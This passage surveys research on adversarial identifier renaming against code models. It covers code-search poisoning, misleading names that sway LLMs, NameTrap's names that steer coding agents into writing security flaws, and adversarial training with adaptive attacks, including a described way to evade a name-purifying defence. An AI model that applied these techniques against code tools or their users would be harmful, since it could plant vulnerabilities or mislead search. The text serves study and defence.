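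If a correct snippet drops from first to second place for one of 20 queries, the MRR falls by 2.5 points. The drop for Nomic-embed-code is thus equivalent to the correct snippet falling to second place for about six of the 20 queries, and the drop for OASIS to about five. Recall at 5, the share of queries with the correct snippet among the first five results, stayed at 95% for Nomic-embed-code and 90% for OASIS, and fell from 95% to 90% for CodeT5+. A single rival can push the correct answer down by only one place, which matters to a program that uses only the first result but is harmless to a programmer who reads the first five.

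Even in the shared collection, Wang and colleagues attacked 50 snippets for each query and used the one that worked best on CodeT5+. An attacker who wants to promote one particular piece of malicious code doesn't have that choice and would probably do worse.

The attack was also weaker on CLARC, a collection of C and C++ functions with longer, more detailed queries. Altering 10% of the irrelevant snippets in CLARC lowered the MRR of Voyage-code-3 from 86.92 to 61.26. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect partly to a larger gap between correct and irrelevant snippets. That explanation fits OASIS and Nomic-embed-code, but the gap for Voyage-code-3 is 0.34 on both CLARC and CosQA. The gain for Voyage-code-3 was only 0.14 on CLARC, about half as large as on CosQA.

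### What transfers from one model to another?

Wang and colleagues removed each part of the attack in turn. They also tested it on two large language models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro, using RepoQA, a test in which the model reads a description and picks the matching function from a set of candidates. Only two of the wrong candidates had new names, again chosen with CodeT5+. The last two columns are averages over five programming languages:

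| Attack | Gain on CodeT5+ | Gain on Nomic-embed-code | GPT-5.4-mini, accuracy (%) | Gemini-3.1-Pro, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 94.6 | 95.0 |
| Full attack | 0.39 | 0.39 | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| Without gradients | 0.31 | 0.35 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Without the query-word term | 0.31 | 0.23 | 88.4 | 86.6 |
| Without the style filter | 0.39 | 0.40 | 90.4 | 91.4 |

On CodeT5+, removing either the gradient or the query-word term weakens the attack by 0.08. On Nomic-embed-code, removing the gradient weakens it by only 0.04, while removing the query-word term weakens it by 0.17. The attack therefore seems to transfer mostly through the query's vocabulary. Without gradients, it mostly puts words from the query, or words like them, into the code, much as some websites repeat popular search terms to rank higher.

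The gradient does contribute something that transfers, since names chosen without the query-word term still gained 0.23 on Nomic-embed-code. Part of that gain may also come from query vocabulary, because the two criteria often agree. In 83% of cases, the token that the full attack chose was already among the 20 with the best first-order scores.

Even the version without gradients depends on CodeT5+, which supplies the embeddings for comparing words and determines which of the five rounds is kept. Wang and colleagues don't test the simplest alternative, which is to copy words from the query into the names without using a model. If copying produced a gain close to 0.35 on Nomic-embed-code, CodeT5+ would be contributing little as a surrogate.

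An attack based on vocabulary would transfer if the victim models all rely on names, and there is good evidence that they do. *CLARC* (2026), which introduced the collection, reports that replacing identifiers with neutral or random ones sharply lowered the search performance of every model tested, including OASIS, Nomic-embed-code and Voyage-code-3. OASIS lost the least among the open models. Wang and colleagues suggest overlapping training data as another possible cause of transfer, but they can't test this because few developers publish what they trained on.

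The two language models lost 17 to 18 percentage points of accuracy on average. GPT-5.4-mini's drop ranged from 14 points in Rust to 22 in C++, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's from 15 in Rust to 20 in C++. Because Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, we can't tell how many of the wrong answers were the renamed functions.

Removing the style filter made the attack very slightly stronger on the embedding models but weaker on the language models, which regained about three quarters of the accuracy they had lost. Wang and colleagues attribute this to names chosen without the filter looking incoherent, which makes them less likely to mislead a language model. High similarity in an embedding model is therefore a poor guide to which names will mislead a language model.

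## Do names still sway large language models?

Most of the victims so far were small models that researchers had trained for one task. Large language models have learned from far more code, and they can work through a program step by step before they answer, so they might be harder to mislead. Whether names still sway them depends on the kind of renaming, and it is easy to confuse three different tests. Take a function `count_even(numbers)` that counts the even numbers in a list:

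- Removing meaningful names turns it into `f1(v1)`. If accuracy falls, the model was probably using information in the old names.
- Substituting misleading names turns it into something like `count_odd(prices)`. If accuracy falls further than it did with neutral names, the model is probably acting on the false information too.
- Searching for the worst name means trying many candidates and keeping the one that does the most damage to a given model. The result describes a worst case, not the effect of ordinary bad naming.

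MHM, ALERT and RNNS all search for names that make a model fail. The code-search attack that lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro by 17 to 18 points also searched for names, but ran its search against a smaller model. Most experiments on large language models instead apply one fixed renaming rule to every program, so the performance losses they report aren't comparable with attack success rates.

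### Four ways to rename a program

Le and colleagues compared four such rules:

| Scheme | New names |
|---|---|
| Neutral | `class1`, `method1`, `var1` |
| Look-alike | Strings of characters that are hard to tell apart |
| Another field | Medical terms such as `adrenaline_fd` |
| Misleading | `compute_max` for a function that adds |

They used two collections of Python programs. ClassEval contains classes with descriptive names, whose median length is about eight characters. LiveCodeBench contains programming contest solutions, in which the median name has two characters.

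One task was to predict a program's output. In a preliminary experiment, renaming lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 76.1% on ClassEval and from 85.4% to 71.2% on LiveCodeBench. The paper doesn't state which model produced these figures. The main experiment used 37 ClassEval programs and 96 LiveCodeBench programs with many branches, and ran each five times on GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder 480B, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. These are the averages over the four models, in per cent:

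| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Neutral | 81.4 | 83.5 |
| Look-alike | 75.8 | 76.3 |
| Another field | 83.3 | 81.1 |
| Misleading | 81.1 | 87.2 |

A program's output doesn't depend on its variable names, so every loss from renaming is an error by the model. Look-alike names did the most harm on both ClassEval and LiveCodeBench. Misleading names did about as much harm as neutral ones on ClassEval, and less on LiveCodeBench.

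### Memory or lost track?

Le and colleagues conclude that familiar names help a model retrieve code and outputs that it memorised in training. To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs whose correct outputs differed from the published ones. A model that answers a new input with the published output is probably recalling it. With the original names, GPT-4o gave the published output on 13 LiveCodeBench samples and Llama 4 Maverick on nine. With look-alike names, each did so on five. With misleading names, GPT-4o did so on two and Llama 4 Maverick on three.

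These models recalled some answers, and renaming made this rarer, but recall doesn't explain the accuracy losses well. Misleading names nearly stopped GPT-4o from giving old outputs, yet its accuracy on LiveCodeBench fell only from 82.9% to 82.3%. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, but it still lost 7.5 points with look-alike names.

A simpler explanation for much of the accuracy loss is that the models mixed up variables. To predict an output, a model has to track each variable's value from line to line, and it can easily pick up the wrong value when two names differ by a single character. On ClassEval, DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 69.3% with look-alike names but only to 88.8% with misleading ones, which fits this explanation. A drop with look-alike names is therefore poor evidence that a model depends on what names mean. Neutral names may cause a milder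 form of the same problem, since `var1` and `var2` are also easier to confuse than `price` and `quantity`.

None of the four is a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), although they were prompted to think step by step. All four now have successors.

### When is it reasonable to rely on a name?

Models' summaries of code depend on names far more than their output predictions do. Le and colleagues had GPT-4o score summaries, including its own, out of 100. After renaming, the score for GPT-4o's class summaries fell from 87.3 to 58.7. DeepSeek V3 had the smallest drop, from 87.7 to 76.7. In one example, GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game when the class had its original names, but after renaming it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid and never mentioned a game.

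On the contest programs, renaming changed the scores much less. The largest loss was 5.6 points, and Llama 4 Maverick gained slightly. The programs' short names already gave the models little information, and the algorithm often shows what such a program is for. The models correctly summarised one function as turning a string into a palindrome, with or without its original names.

A summary can score lower even when the model has understood the code. Minesweeper has distinctive rules, so an expert could probably identify it from the operations. But if a class stores pairs of strings and looks up one by the other, only the names show whether it is a phone book or a dictionary. Without them, "stores and retrieves pairs of strings" is the right summary, even though it matches the reference less well.

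A misleading name gives the model evidence that conflicts with the code. If a function called `compute_max` returns a sum, a summary that describes it as returning the largest value is false. A good summary describes it as returning a sum, and might add that the name looks wrong.

Completing a half-written function is the hardest case to judge. The existing lines limit what the function can do, but its name may be the only statement of its purpose. If the name and the existing lines disagree, the task may have no single correct answer.

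### Do models follow the wrong name?

If a model's accuracy drops after renaming, it may have used the new names to infer what the program does, or the names may only have disrupted its processing of the code. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) tested for the first possibility by replacing a program's names with those from an unrelated program, the donor, and checking whether the model's answers moved towards what the donor does. They call excessive reliance on names "lexical superstition" and their test framework Face/Off.

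In the clearest test, the model received a function with two descriptions, one of the function itself and one of the donor, and had to choose the right one. Guessing would be right half the time. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
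| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |

With neutral names, the last three models were still right about 99% of the time, so the rest of the code contained enough information to choose the right description. The donor's names then lowered their accuracy by 20 to 25 points, because the models chose the description that matched those names.

The same happened when the models had to complete functions from HumanEval, a collection of short programming problems, given only the signature and the first lines of the body. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 completed 86.2% correctly with the original names, 89.4% with neutral names and 57.5% with a donor's names. In one example, the original function computed the mean absolute deviation of a list, starting with the mean. When the function was renamed `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo continued it with code that counted even and odd numbers and returned the difference.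 Counting even and odd numbers doesn't require a mean, so the model disregarded evidence that the new name was wrong. But a programmer given the same fragment might also be unsure whether the mistake was in the name or the first line.

Shen and colleagues also looked for a task in which names should hardly matter. They chose 317 variables whose types followed from the surrounding code, for example because the program assigned them a list, and asked three models for the type. Giving the variable a neutral or misleading name changed accuracy by at most 3.2 points, sometimes improving it, and no difference from the original name was statistically significant. They take this as a limit on lexical superstition, since names have little influence when nearby code determines the answer. However, the renaming in this test was also much gentler, because it changed only one variable's name.

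A further experiment suggests why summaries are so sensitive to names. GPT-3.5-turbo's summaries of intact code with its original names scored 18.75 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording they share, in the same order, with a reference summary. When the researchers shuffled all the code's tokens but kept the original names, the score fell only to 15.04. Summaries of intact code with neutral names scored about the same, at 14.97. A summary can score well on ROUGE-L by mentioning the right topic, though, even if it doesn't accurately describe what the code does.

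Prompts that warned the models about misleading names improved several scores on programs with a donor's names, but none brought them up to the scores on the original programs. Some of these prompts included examples of misleading names, and others told the model to replace all names with neutral ones before summarising.

The study appeared in September 2026, but its four large models date from 2024. None of them is a reasoning model.

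### Does reasoning remove the effect?

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared seven small models with 50 computer-science students. The task was to predict the output of 20 short functions in Python and JavaScript. Each function had several versions, including one with meaningless names and one with misleading names. These are some of the accuracies in per cent:

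| Who predicted | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B (reasoning) | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (not reasoning) | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |

Both of these reasoning models handled meaningless names well, but misleading names lowered their accuracy by 10 to 12 points. Most of the DeepSeek model's loss came from JavaScript, where its accuracy fell from 58% to 38%. In Python, it fell from 70% to 65%.

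This differs from the results of Le and colleagues, where misleading names did about as much harm as neutral ones, or less. Model size may be one reason, since the models here have at most 8 billion parameters. The prompts may be another, since these accuracies are averages over 21 prompt designs, and some designs left the model very little room to reason, such as one that capped the answer at 50 tokens.

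The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that these students relied on the structure of the code. But the 55.6% seems to represent 15 correct answers out of 27, and that sample is too small to show that misleading names help.

The versions that the students found hard also tended to be hard for the four reasoning models, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. For the other three models, the correlations were between 0.02 and 0.10. On a separate set of programs, models used about as many reasoning tokens to reach correct answers with misleading names as with meaningless ones.

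Larger models did much better in an experiment by Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* It used CRUXEval, a collection of short Python functions with inputs whose outputs the model has to predict. The researchers replaced the names with common ones from popular Python projects, drawn at random. The new names look normal but usually have nothing to do with the function. The accuracies in per cent were:

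| Model | Original names | Random real names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.24 | 98.37 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.20 | 93.88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.24 | 75.75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 66.13 | 61.25 |

Gemini 3 Pro's loss was too small to be statistically significant. GPT-5.2 lost over 23 points, but this isn't strong evidence that names sway it, because other changes had nearly the same effect. Its accuracy was 76.40% when Spiess and colleagues changed the structure of the code instead, and 79.61% when they kept the code and changed the inputs. On 684 of the original functions with their original inputs, its accuracy fell from 99.12% to 76.17% when they changed only the instructions in the prompt. The new instructions told the model to pay attention to types and exceptions.

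The drop is therefore weak evidence about the effect of names in particular. GPT-5.2 seems to have done exceptionally well only on the exact published combination of prompt, program and input, perhaps because it had seen that combination in training. The experiment also used the default settings, so it's unclear how much the model reasoned before answering.

*TREAT* (2025) supports the view that reasoning helps. Reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost no more than 3% of their performance on average under a range of changes that preserve a program's behaviour, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 lost more than 20%. These figures don't isolate the effect of renaming. The most harmful change was adding misleading comments, which can be more explicitly false than variable names.

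### Names as a guide to a large project

A model can trace a ten-line function, but an agent that fixes bugs in a large project has to decide which files to open, and names help it decide. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects.

They placed a translator between the agent and the project. It replaces the project's own names word by word, so if `Query` becomes `Ledger` and `Set` becomes `Suite`, then `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite` wherever the agent encounters it. File paths and the bug report change in the same way. The translator converts the agent's commands back before they run, so the underlying project keeps its names and can't break because of the renaming. The same agent software ran on three models:

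| Model | Bugs fixed, original names (%) | Bugs fixed, new names (%) | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 40.4 | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 66.8 | 112% |

Renaming did more damage than rewording the bug report, reordering definitions or rewriting the code near the bug. When Chen and colleagues combined all four changes, the agent spent over 80% of its additional actions finding and reading code. For one bug in the web framework Django, it took 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

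The researchers attribute much of the loss to memory of these public projects. To check this, they applied all four changes to 110 bugs newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model fixed 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the changes, so the changes did not seem to make the bugs harder in themselves. But on the older bugs, the four changes together had reduced this model's successes by about a quarter. The same relative loss here would be only four or five bugs, which a test of this size could easily miss.

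An agent may remember the published fix, which makes the benchmark misleading, or it may know how Django is organised, as an experienced developer would, which is useful in real work. Renaming disrupts both kinds of memory. It also replaces informative names with ones like `Ledger` that suggest something else, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect comes from losing the good names and how much from adding bad ones.

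### Knowing better and keeping the name anyway

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6, which now has successors, kept wrong names while apparently understanding the code. The main test program simulates objects that push one another apart. In it, `attraction` replaced the correct name `repulsion`, and `amplification` replaced `damping`. An obfuscator then scrambled the control flow and moved the names into an encoded table. The model had to turn the result back into readable code.

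In one test, the model returned the wrong names in all 12 runs, three for each of four prompts. One prompt asked the model to check every name against the mathematics, and another warned that the names might be deliberately false. Yet in 15 of 17 runs with wrong names, the model described the operation correctly, for example by writing a comment about repulsion beside a variable called `attraction`. The author was the only person who scored these descriptions and knew which names were wrong.

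Changing the task worked better than adding warnings. When the prompt asked for a fresh implementation instead of a deobfuscated version, `attraction` remained in one run out of five and `amplification` in none. In a second program, which finds paths on a grid, the wrong names disappeared in all five runs. The model also corrected wrong names in code that was readable from the start, though the author tried this only once per program.

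Keeping the names isn't clearly an error when the instruction is only to deobfuscate, because that can mean recovering the text the programmer wrote, which contained the wrong names. This argument is weaker when the prompt asks the model to check each name. The model kept `combustion` as a name for the repulsive force as consistently as it kept `attraction`, even when all the other new names were equally unsuitable, so plausibility doesn't explain the result. With two programs and essentially one model, the study can't establish how common this behaviour is.

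### What happens when someone chooses the names?

*NameTrap* belongs with the searches because it finds its names through repeated trials. It tests whether the names in an existing file can influence new code. An agent fills in a missing part of the file, and the attack succeeds if security scanners find the intended flaw in the result. Success rates across six coding agents averaged 31.1% with names chosen by the attack, 11.8% with random names and 6.6% with neutral ones. All six agents ran the same open model, Qwen-3.5-27B, so these averages don't show how larger models would behave.

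The researchers used only files that had never led to the flaw in ten attempts with their original names. Ten attempts can't establish a rate of zero, because a file that leads to the flaw 6.6% of the time would pass this screening about half the time (0.934¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). Neutral names may therefore have had no effect, even though the rate with them was 6.6%. Chance in the screening can't explain the 31.1% rate with the chosen names, because a file with that rate would pass only about 2% of the time.

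The comparison with random names matters most because it shows that the choice of names had an effect beyond the disruption caused by renaming. The agents had some reason to consider the names, since programmers are expected to follow a file's conventions when they extend it. But a name that describes data as trusted is not evidence that the data is safe.

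## Does adversarial training stop renaming attacks?

Adversarial training tries to stop misleading names from fooling a model by training it on such names together with the correct answers. How much this helps depends on which names the training uses, and testing only with old attacks can make it look far more effective than it is.

### A maximum inside a minimum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training programs small. Adversarial training replaces each program's loss with the highest loss an attacker could cause by renaming:

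min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in R(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here x is a program, y is its correct answer, R(x) is the set of permitted renamings of x, and L is the loss. The inner maximization is a renaming attack, which searches for the names that give the highest loss while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the loss while those names stay fixed. Training alternates between the two.

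Suppose a variable has three permitted names, on which the model's losses are 0.4, 1.1 and 0.9. The inner level picks the second name. The outer level then changes the weights, which lowers the loss on the second name to 0.5 but raises the loss on the third to 1.0. The third name is now the worst, so the inner level has to search again. If training kept using the second name, it would keep reducing the loss on that name while the loss on the third stayed high.

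In practice, nobody solves the inner level exactly. A search that tests a few hundred names finds only the worst of those, so a low loss on the tested names doesn't prove that the loss is low on the rest.

### Training on real renamed programs

Ramakrishnan and colleagues searched over actual programs at the inner level, using their eight changes with holes and choosing names by gradient. Doing this for every program at every training step would be very slow, because the changes require a parser outside the network. They therefore took several shortcuts:

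- They prepared all the programs with holes before training.
- They trained only against single changes, not sequences of changes.
- They recomputed the names after each pass through the training data for seq2seq, and after every second pass for code2seq.
- They chose one change for a whole batch of programs, whichever raised the batch's loss most.

The loss weighted the original programs at 0.4 and the altered ones at 0.6 to protect accuracy on ordinary code.

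The table shows F1 on ordinary programs and under an attack that picks the most damaging of the eight changes. The attack uses the gradients of the model under test, so it computes new names for each trained model. "Random names" means the same training procedure with the holes filled at random:

| Model and training | Java, ordinary | Java, attacked | Python, ordinary | Python, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
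| seq2seq, normal | 37.8 | 23.3 | 28.9 | 16.2 |
| seq2seq, random names | 40.0 | 27.5 | 36.6 | 29.8 |
| seq2seq, names by gradient | 40.7 | 32.0 | 36.2 | 32.2 |
| code2seq, normal | 41.4 | 24.6 | 37.4 | 21.0 |
| code2seq, random names | 42.3 | 28.1 | 37.6 | 22.5 |
| code2seq, names by gradient | 43.6 | 31.6 | 37.3 | 23.8 |

Adversarial training helped in every case and rarely hurt performance on ordinary programs. For seq2seq, much of the benefit came from varying the names rather than from finding the worst ones. Training with random names accounts for 13.6 of the 16.0 points that seq2seq gained under attack in Python, and 4.2 of the 8.7 points in Java.

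The gains were smaller for code2seq, which still lost 13.5 points to the attack in Python after adversarial training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect this is because a single change affects many of the paths code2seq uses to make its prediction.

Adversarial training against single changes also helped against attacks that made five changes in a row. On a second Java collection, this stronger attack lowered F1 to 9.8 for a normally trained seq2seq model and to 29.7 for an adversarially trained one.

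In these tests, the attack had one try at each name, as in training, so a search that tries several candidates might do more damage. The results also combine all eight changes, so they don't show how much protection the models gained against renaming alone.

### SPACE: training on vectors that belong to no name

*Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (Li, Wu and Zhao, 2022) introduces SPACE, which adds a small vector to each name's embedding instead of searching through real names. It uses the gradient to adjust that vector so that it increases the network's loss as much as possible. The resulting embedding usually doesn't correspond to any program text, but the network can still compute a loss from it.

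If a program has n tokens and each embedding has d entries, the perturbation is a matrix δ with n rows and d columns. The inner level of the objective becomes

max over δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, E + δ, y),

where E is the matrix of embeddings and ‖δ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. It is the L2 norm of the matrix written out as one long vector. The permitted perturbations form a ball of radius ε around the original program.

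SPACE uses two rules to make the perturbation follow the structure of code. Keywords and punctuation get rows of zeros, so only the embeddings of identifiers change. All occurrences of an identifier share the same perturbation, just as a real renaming gives them all the same new name. An identifier with two tokens has two rows, one per token, and SPACE copies both wherever the identifier occurs.

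For each batch of programs, training proceeds as follows:

1. Set every identifier's perturbation to zero.
2. Copy the perturbations to all occurrences and add them to the embeddings.
3. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss, both for the weights and for each identifier's perturbation.
4. Move each perturbation a fixed distance η along its gradient. If its norm now exceeds ε, scale it back to ε.
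5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been three rounds, then update the weights with the average of the three weight gradients.

For example, if an identifier's two rows are (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4), their Frobenius norm is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. With ε = 0.25, step 4 halves every entry. The published algorithm applies this limit to each identifier separately, although the objective above limits the whole matrix. An identifier that occurs three times can therefore shift the whole matrix by √3 × ε.

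The first round uses the unchanged program because the perturbations start at zero. Training therefore updates the weights on the original program as well as on two perturbed versions, which may help preserve accuracy.

### How much did SPACE help?

Li and colleagues tested variants of the method on GraphCodeBERT for defect detection. (They call the dataset Defects4J, but cite the paper that introduced Devign.) The last two columns give attack success rates in per cent:

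| Training | Accuracy (%) | MHM | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 64.06 | 55.17 | 76.95 |
| Extra copies with real code changes | 63.47 | 56.24 | 75.91 |
| Random vectors on all tokens | 64.41 | 54.89 | 74.75 |
| Gradient vectors on all tokens | 64.45 | 52.36 | 73.53 |
| Random vectors, shared by identifier | 65.08 | 50.27 | 69.54 |
| SPACE | 66.12 | 44.32 | 65.89 |

SPACE lowered the success rate of both attacks by about 11 points. Most of the improvement against ALERT came from two structural rules: perturb only identifiers, and move all occurrences of an identifier together. Random vectors that followed these rules lowered the success rate by 7.4 points, and choosing the vectors by gradient lowered it by another 3.7. Li and colleagues argue that moving a keyword's embedding could change what the program means. A simpler explanation is that the rules make the perturbations resemble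 what the attacks do.

The model is still very vulnerable with SPACE. If ALERT attacked every function the model classified correctly, accuracy would fall to about 15% with normal training and 23% with SPACE, both well below guessing.

The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Each result comes from a single training run, on a task where predictions often differ between runs. The success rates for normal training, 55.17% and 76.95%, are identical to those published with ALERT for a separately trained GraphCodeBERT, so part of the improvement may come from differences between the two models rather than between the training methods.

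The accuracy gains are more convincing because they also appear in other tasks. In code search, SPACE raised the average mean reciprocal rank over six languages from 69.3 to 70.2 for CodeBERT and from 71.3 to 72.4 for GraphCodeBERT. On a Python test set where all function arguments had neutral names, it raised CodeBERT's score from 27.2 to 32.6.

### Why a small ball can miss the next name

The swap function from the first section shows how a model can withstand small changes to a name's embedding and still fail when the name is replaced. Before the renaming, the model scored `swap` 0.1 higher than `main`. Moving the embedding of `a` by at most 0.1 in any direction shrinks this lead by at most 0.073, so the model still predicts `swap`. But the embedding of `argc` is at a distance of 1 from that of `a`, and renaming `a` to `argc` reduces the lead by 0.275, which changes the prediction.

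A larger ball around `a`, wide enough to reach `argc`, would also contain the embeddings of `int`, `;` and `=`, which are at distances of 0.73, 0.42 and 0.71 from `a`. The model would then have to give the correct answer even when a variable's vector was close to that of a semicolon. Training it to do so could make it ignore useful information in names.

SPACE seems to take very small steps. For defect detection, the step size η was 0.0005. As written, the algorithm moves an identifier's embedding by at most 0.001 before the last weight gradient is computed. In one version of OLMo-1B, a typical input embedding has a length of about 0.9, so two of them at right angles are about 1.3 apart. CodeBERT's embeddings may be closer together, but probably not a thousand times closer.

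Even a large perturbation δ cannot represent a renaming that changes the number of tokens, because δ has one row for each token of the original program.

Training on small perturbations can still help with distant names if it makes the model depend less on identifiers in general. That would explain why SPACE made MHM and ALERT less effective even though its perturbations did not cover the names used in those attacks. But the method doesn't guarantee this, so the protection has to be measured with real names.

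### New attacks on trained models

Zhang and colleagues ran such a test with RNNS, their search through a pool of real names. They attacked three CodeBERT models that ALERT's developers had fine-tuned on ALERT's adversarial examples. The table compares the results with those for their own undefended CodeBERT models, in per cent:

| Task | RNNS, undefended | RNNS, trained on ALERT | MHM, undefended | MHM, trained on ALERT |
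|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 69.18 | 95.37 | 50.51 | 92.23 |
| Clone detection | 46.50 | 12.90 | 39.66 | 28.17 |
| Authorship | 73.39 | 51.88 | 64.70 | 43.26 |

Adversarial training seems to have helped with clone detection and authorship attribution, but the adversarially trained defect detector had almost no protection against RNNS, which fooled it in 95.37% of cases. That is 26 points higher than the rate for the undefended model, but the training may not be the cause. Different groups trained the two models, and Zhang and colleagues don't report the defended model's accuracy on ordinary programs. The two rates may also cover different functions, because the models may not have classified the same ones correctly before the attack.

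The same detector had looked robust in an easier test by ALERT's developers, where it correctly classified 88.11% of the adversarial examples that had fooled the original model. It had learned to handle those examples, but a new search easily found others that fooled it.

Zhang and colleagues also retrained CodeBERT on examples from RNNS. They used contrastive training, which generally teaches a model to give similar vectors to an original and its altered version, and different vectors to unrelated programs. These are the success rates before and after, in per cent:

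| Attack | Defects, before | Defects, after | Authorship, before | Authorship, after | Java exercises, before | Java exercises, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNNS | 69.18 | 40.46 | 73.39 | 19.81 | 75.12 | 19.67 |
| MHM | 50.51 | 23.69 | 64.70 | 23.58 | 74.03 | 6.65 |
| ALERT | 52.29 | 24.53 | 34.98 | 14.28 | 50.50 | 42.91 |

Here, 69.18% is a fair baseline for 40.46% because the same group used the same kind of model, data and attack, and accuracy on ordinary functions was similar (63.76% before retraining and 65.14% after). But the paper doesn't state whether the attacks searched for new examples on the retrained models. If they reused old ones, the improvement is probably overstated.

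The difference between 95.37% and 40.46% doesn't isolate the benefit of training on RNNS examples instead of ALERT's, because the training method also changed and the second model faced the attack that had produced its training data.

Adversarial training can protect a model much better against one attack than against another. On the Java exercises, training on RNNS examples cut RNNS's success rate by 55 points but ALERT's by fewer than 8. As a result, ALERT went from being the weakest of the three attacks on this task to being by far the strongest.

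### A search model that learned the old attack

Wang and colleagues tested adversarial training against their code-search attack, which renames identifiers in an irrelevant snippet so that it matches a query. They fine-tuned a "robust-only" version of CodeT5+ solely to rank the correct snippet above renamed snippets aimed at the same query. They also fine-tuned a "mixed" version on both this task and ordinary pairs of queries and snippets.

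The next table gives recall at 5 in per cent and the average gain in similarity from each attack, multiplied by 100. The fixed attacks used names chosen on the original CodeT5+ or on another search model, OASIS. The recomputed attack chose new names using the fine-tuned model's own gradients:

| Version of CodeT5+ | Recall at 5 | Fixed attack, CodeT5+ | Fixed attack, OASIS | Recomputed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
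| Original | 88.0 | 39.90 | 22.25 | – |
| Robust-only | 42.6 | −22.70 | −15.70 | 7.14 |
| Mixed | 89.4 | 4.00 | 4.42 | 34.70 |

After robust-only training, the new names in the fixed attacks lowered a snippet's similarity to the query instead of raising it. The training also halved recall, possibly because the model learned to score snippets lower when their names resemble the query, and correct snippets often have such names. The small gain of 7.14 under the recomputed attack is hard to interpret, because a model that separates correct from irrelevant snippets poorly may produce a narrower range of similarities, in which a small gain can still change the ranking.

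Mixed training made the model resistant to particular names, but the attack still worked with others. Training kept search quality intact and removed 90% of the original attack's gain when the names were fixed. Recomputing the names restored the gain to 34.70, or 87% of what the attack achieved on the original model.

The new names also raised similarity on models that had received no such training, by 29.93 on Nomic-embed-code and 22.61 on Voyage-code-3. Names chosen on the original CodeT5+ raised it by 39.25 and 27.13. Mixed training therefore made CodeT5+ only a somewhat worse surrogate for attacks on other search engines.

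### Which recent defences face a new attack?

A test is adaptive if the attacker knows about the defence and designs or reruns the attack against it. For renaming, this means searching for new names on the adversarially trained model, with at least as many attempts as before. If the defence includes a filter, the search has to include it too. The results for the Java exercises suggest trying several attacks with different sets of candidate names.

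*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) describes an adaptive test on the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The attack hides misleading text in five kinds of places, including identifiers and comments. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of all five, then optimised new misleading text against the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning gave the largest improvement of the three defences they tried, but it protected some places much better than others and reduced accuracy somewhat.

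Another of the three defences makes five copies of each function, randomly renames up to two identifiers in each copy, and takes a majority vote. It did little against names chosen by gradient, and a rough calculation shows why. If only one of a function's eight identifiers has a harmful name, renaming two at random removes that name from a given copy 25% of the time, and from at least three of the five copies only about 10% of the time.

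Other defences try to repair the names before the model reads them. *Evaluate-and-Purify* (Mu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model to rate how natural a program's names are and to replace suspicious ones. On stored adversarial examples from four attacks, this restored the correct answer in 87% to 99% of cases, depending on the task and the model attacked. Adversarial fine-tuning did so in 75% to 92% of cases in most settings, but with CodeGPT it did so in only 66% of cases for code summarisation and 21% for clone detection.

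Mu and colleagues also tested the repair on examples from RNNS, which their training data did not include, and it worked for 87% to 99.5% of them. This tests whether the defence generalises to another attack, but it isn't an adaptive test because RNNS doesn't search for names that would survive the repair. An attacker who knew about the defence could run each candidate through the same language model and keep only the names it leaves unchanged. This would make the attack take more computation and might leave few harmful names to choose from, but the paper doesn't measure either effect.

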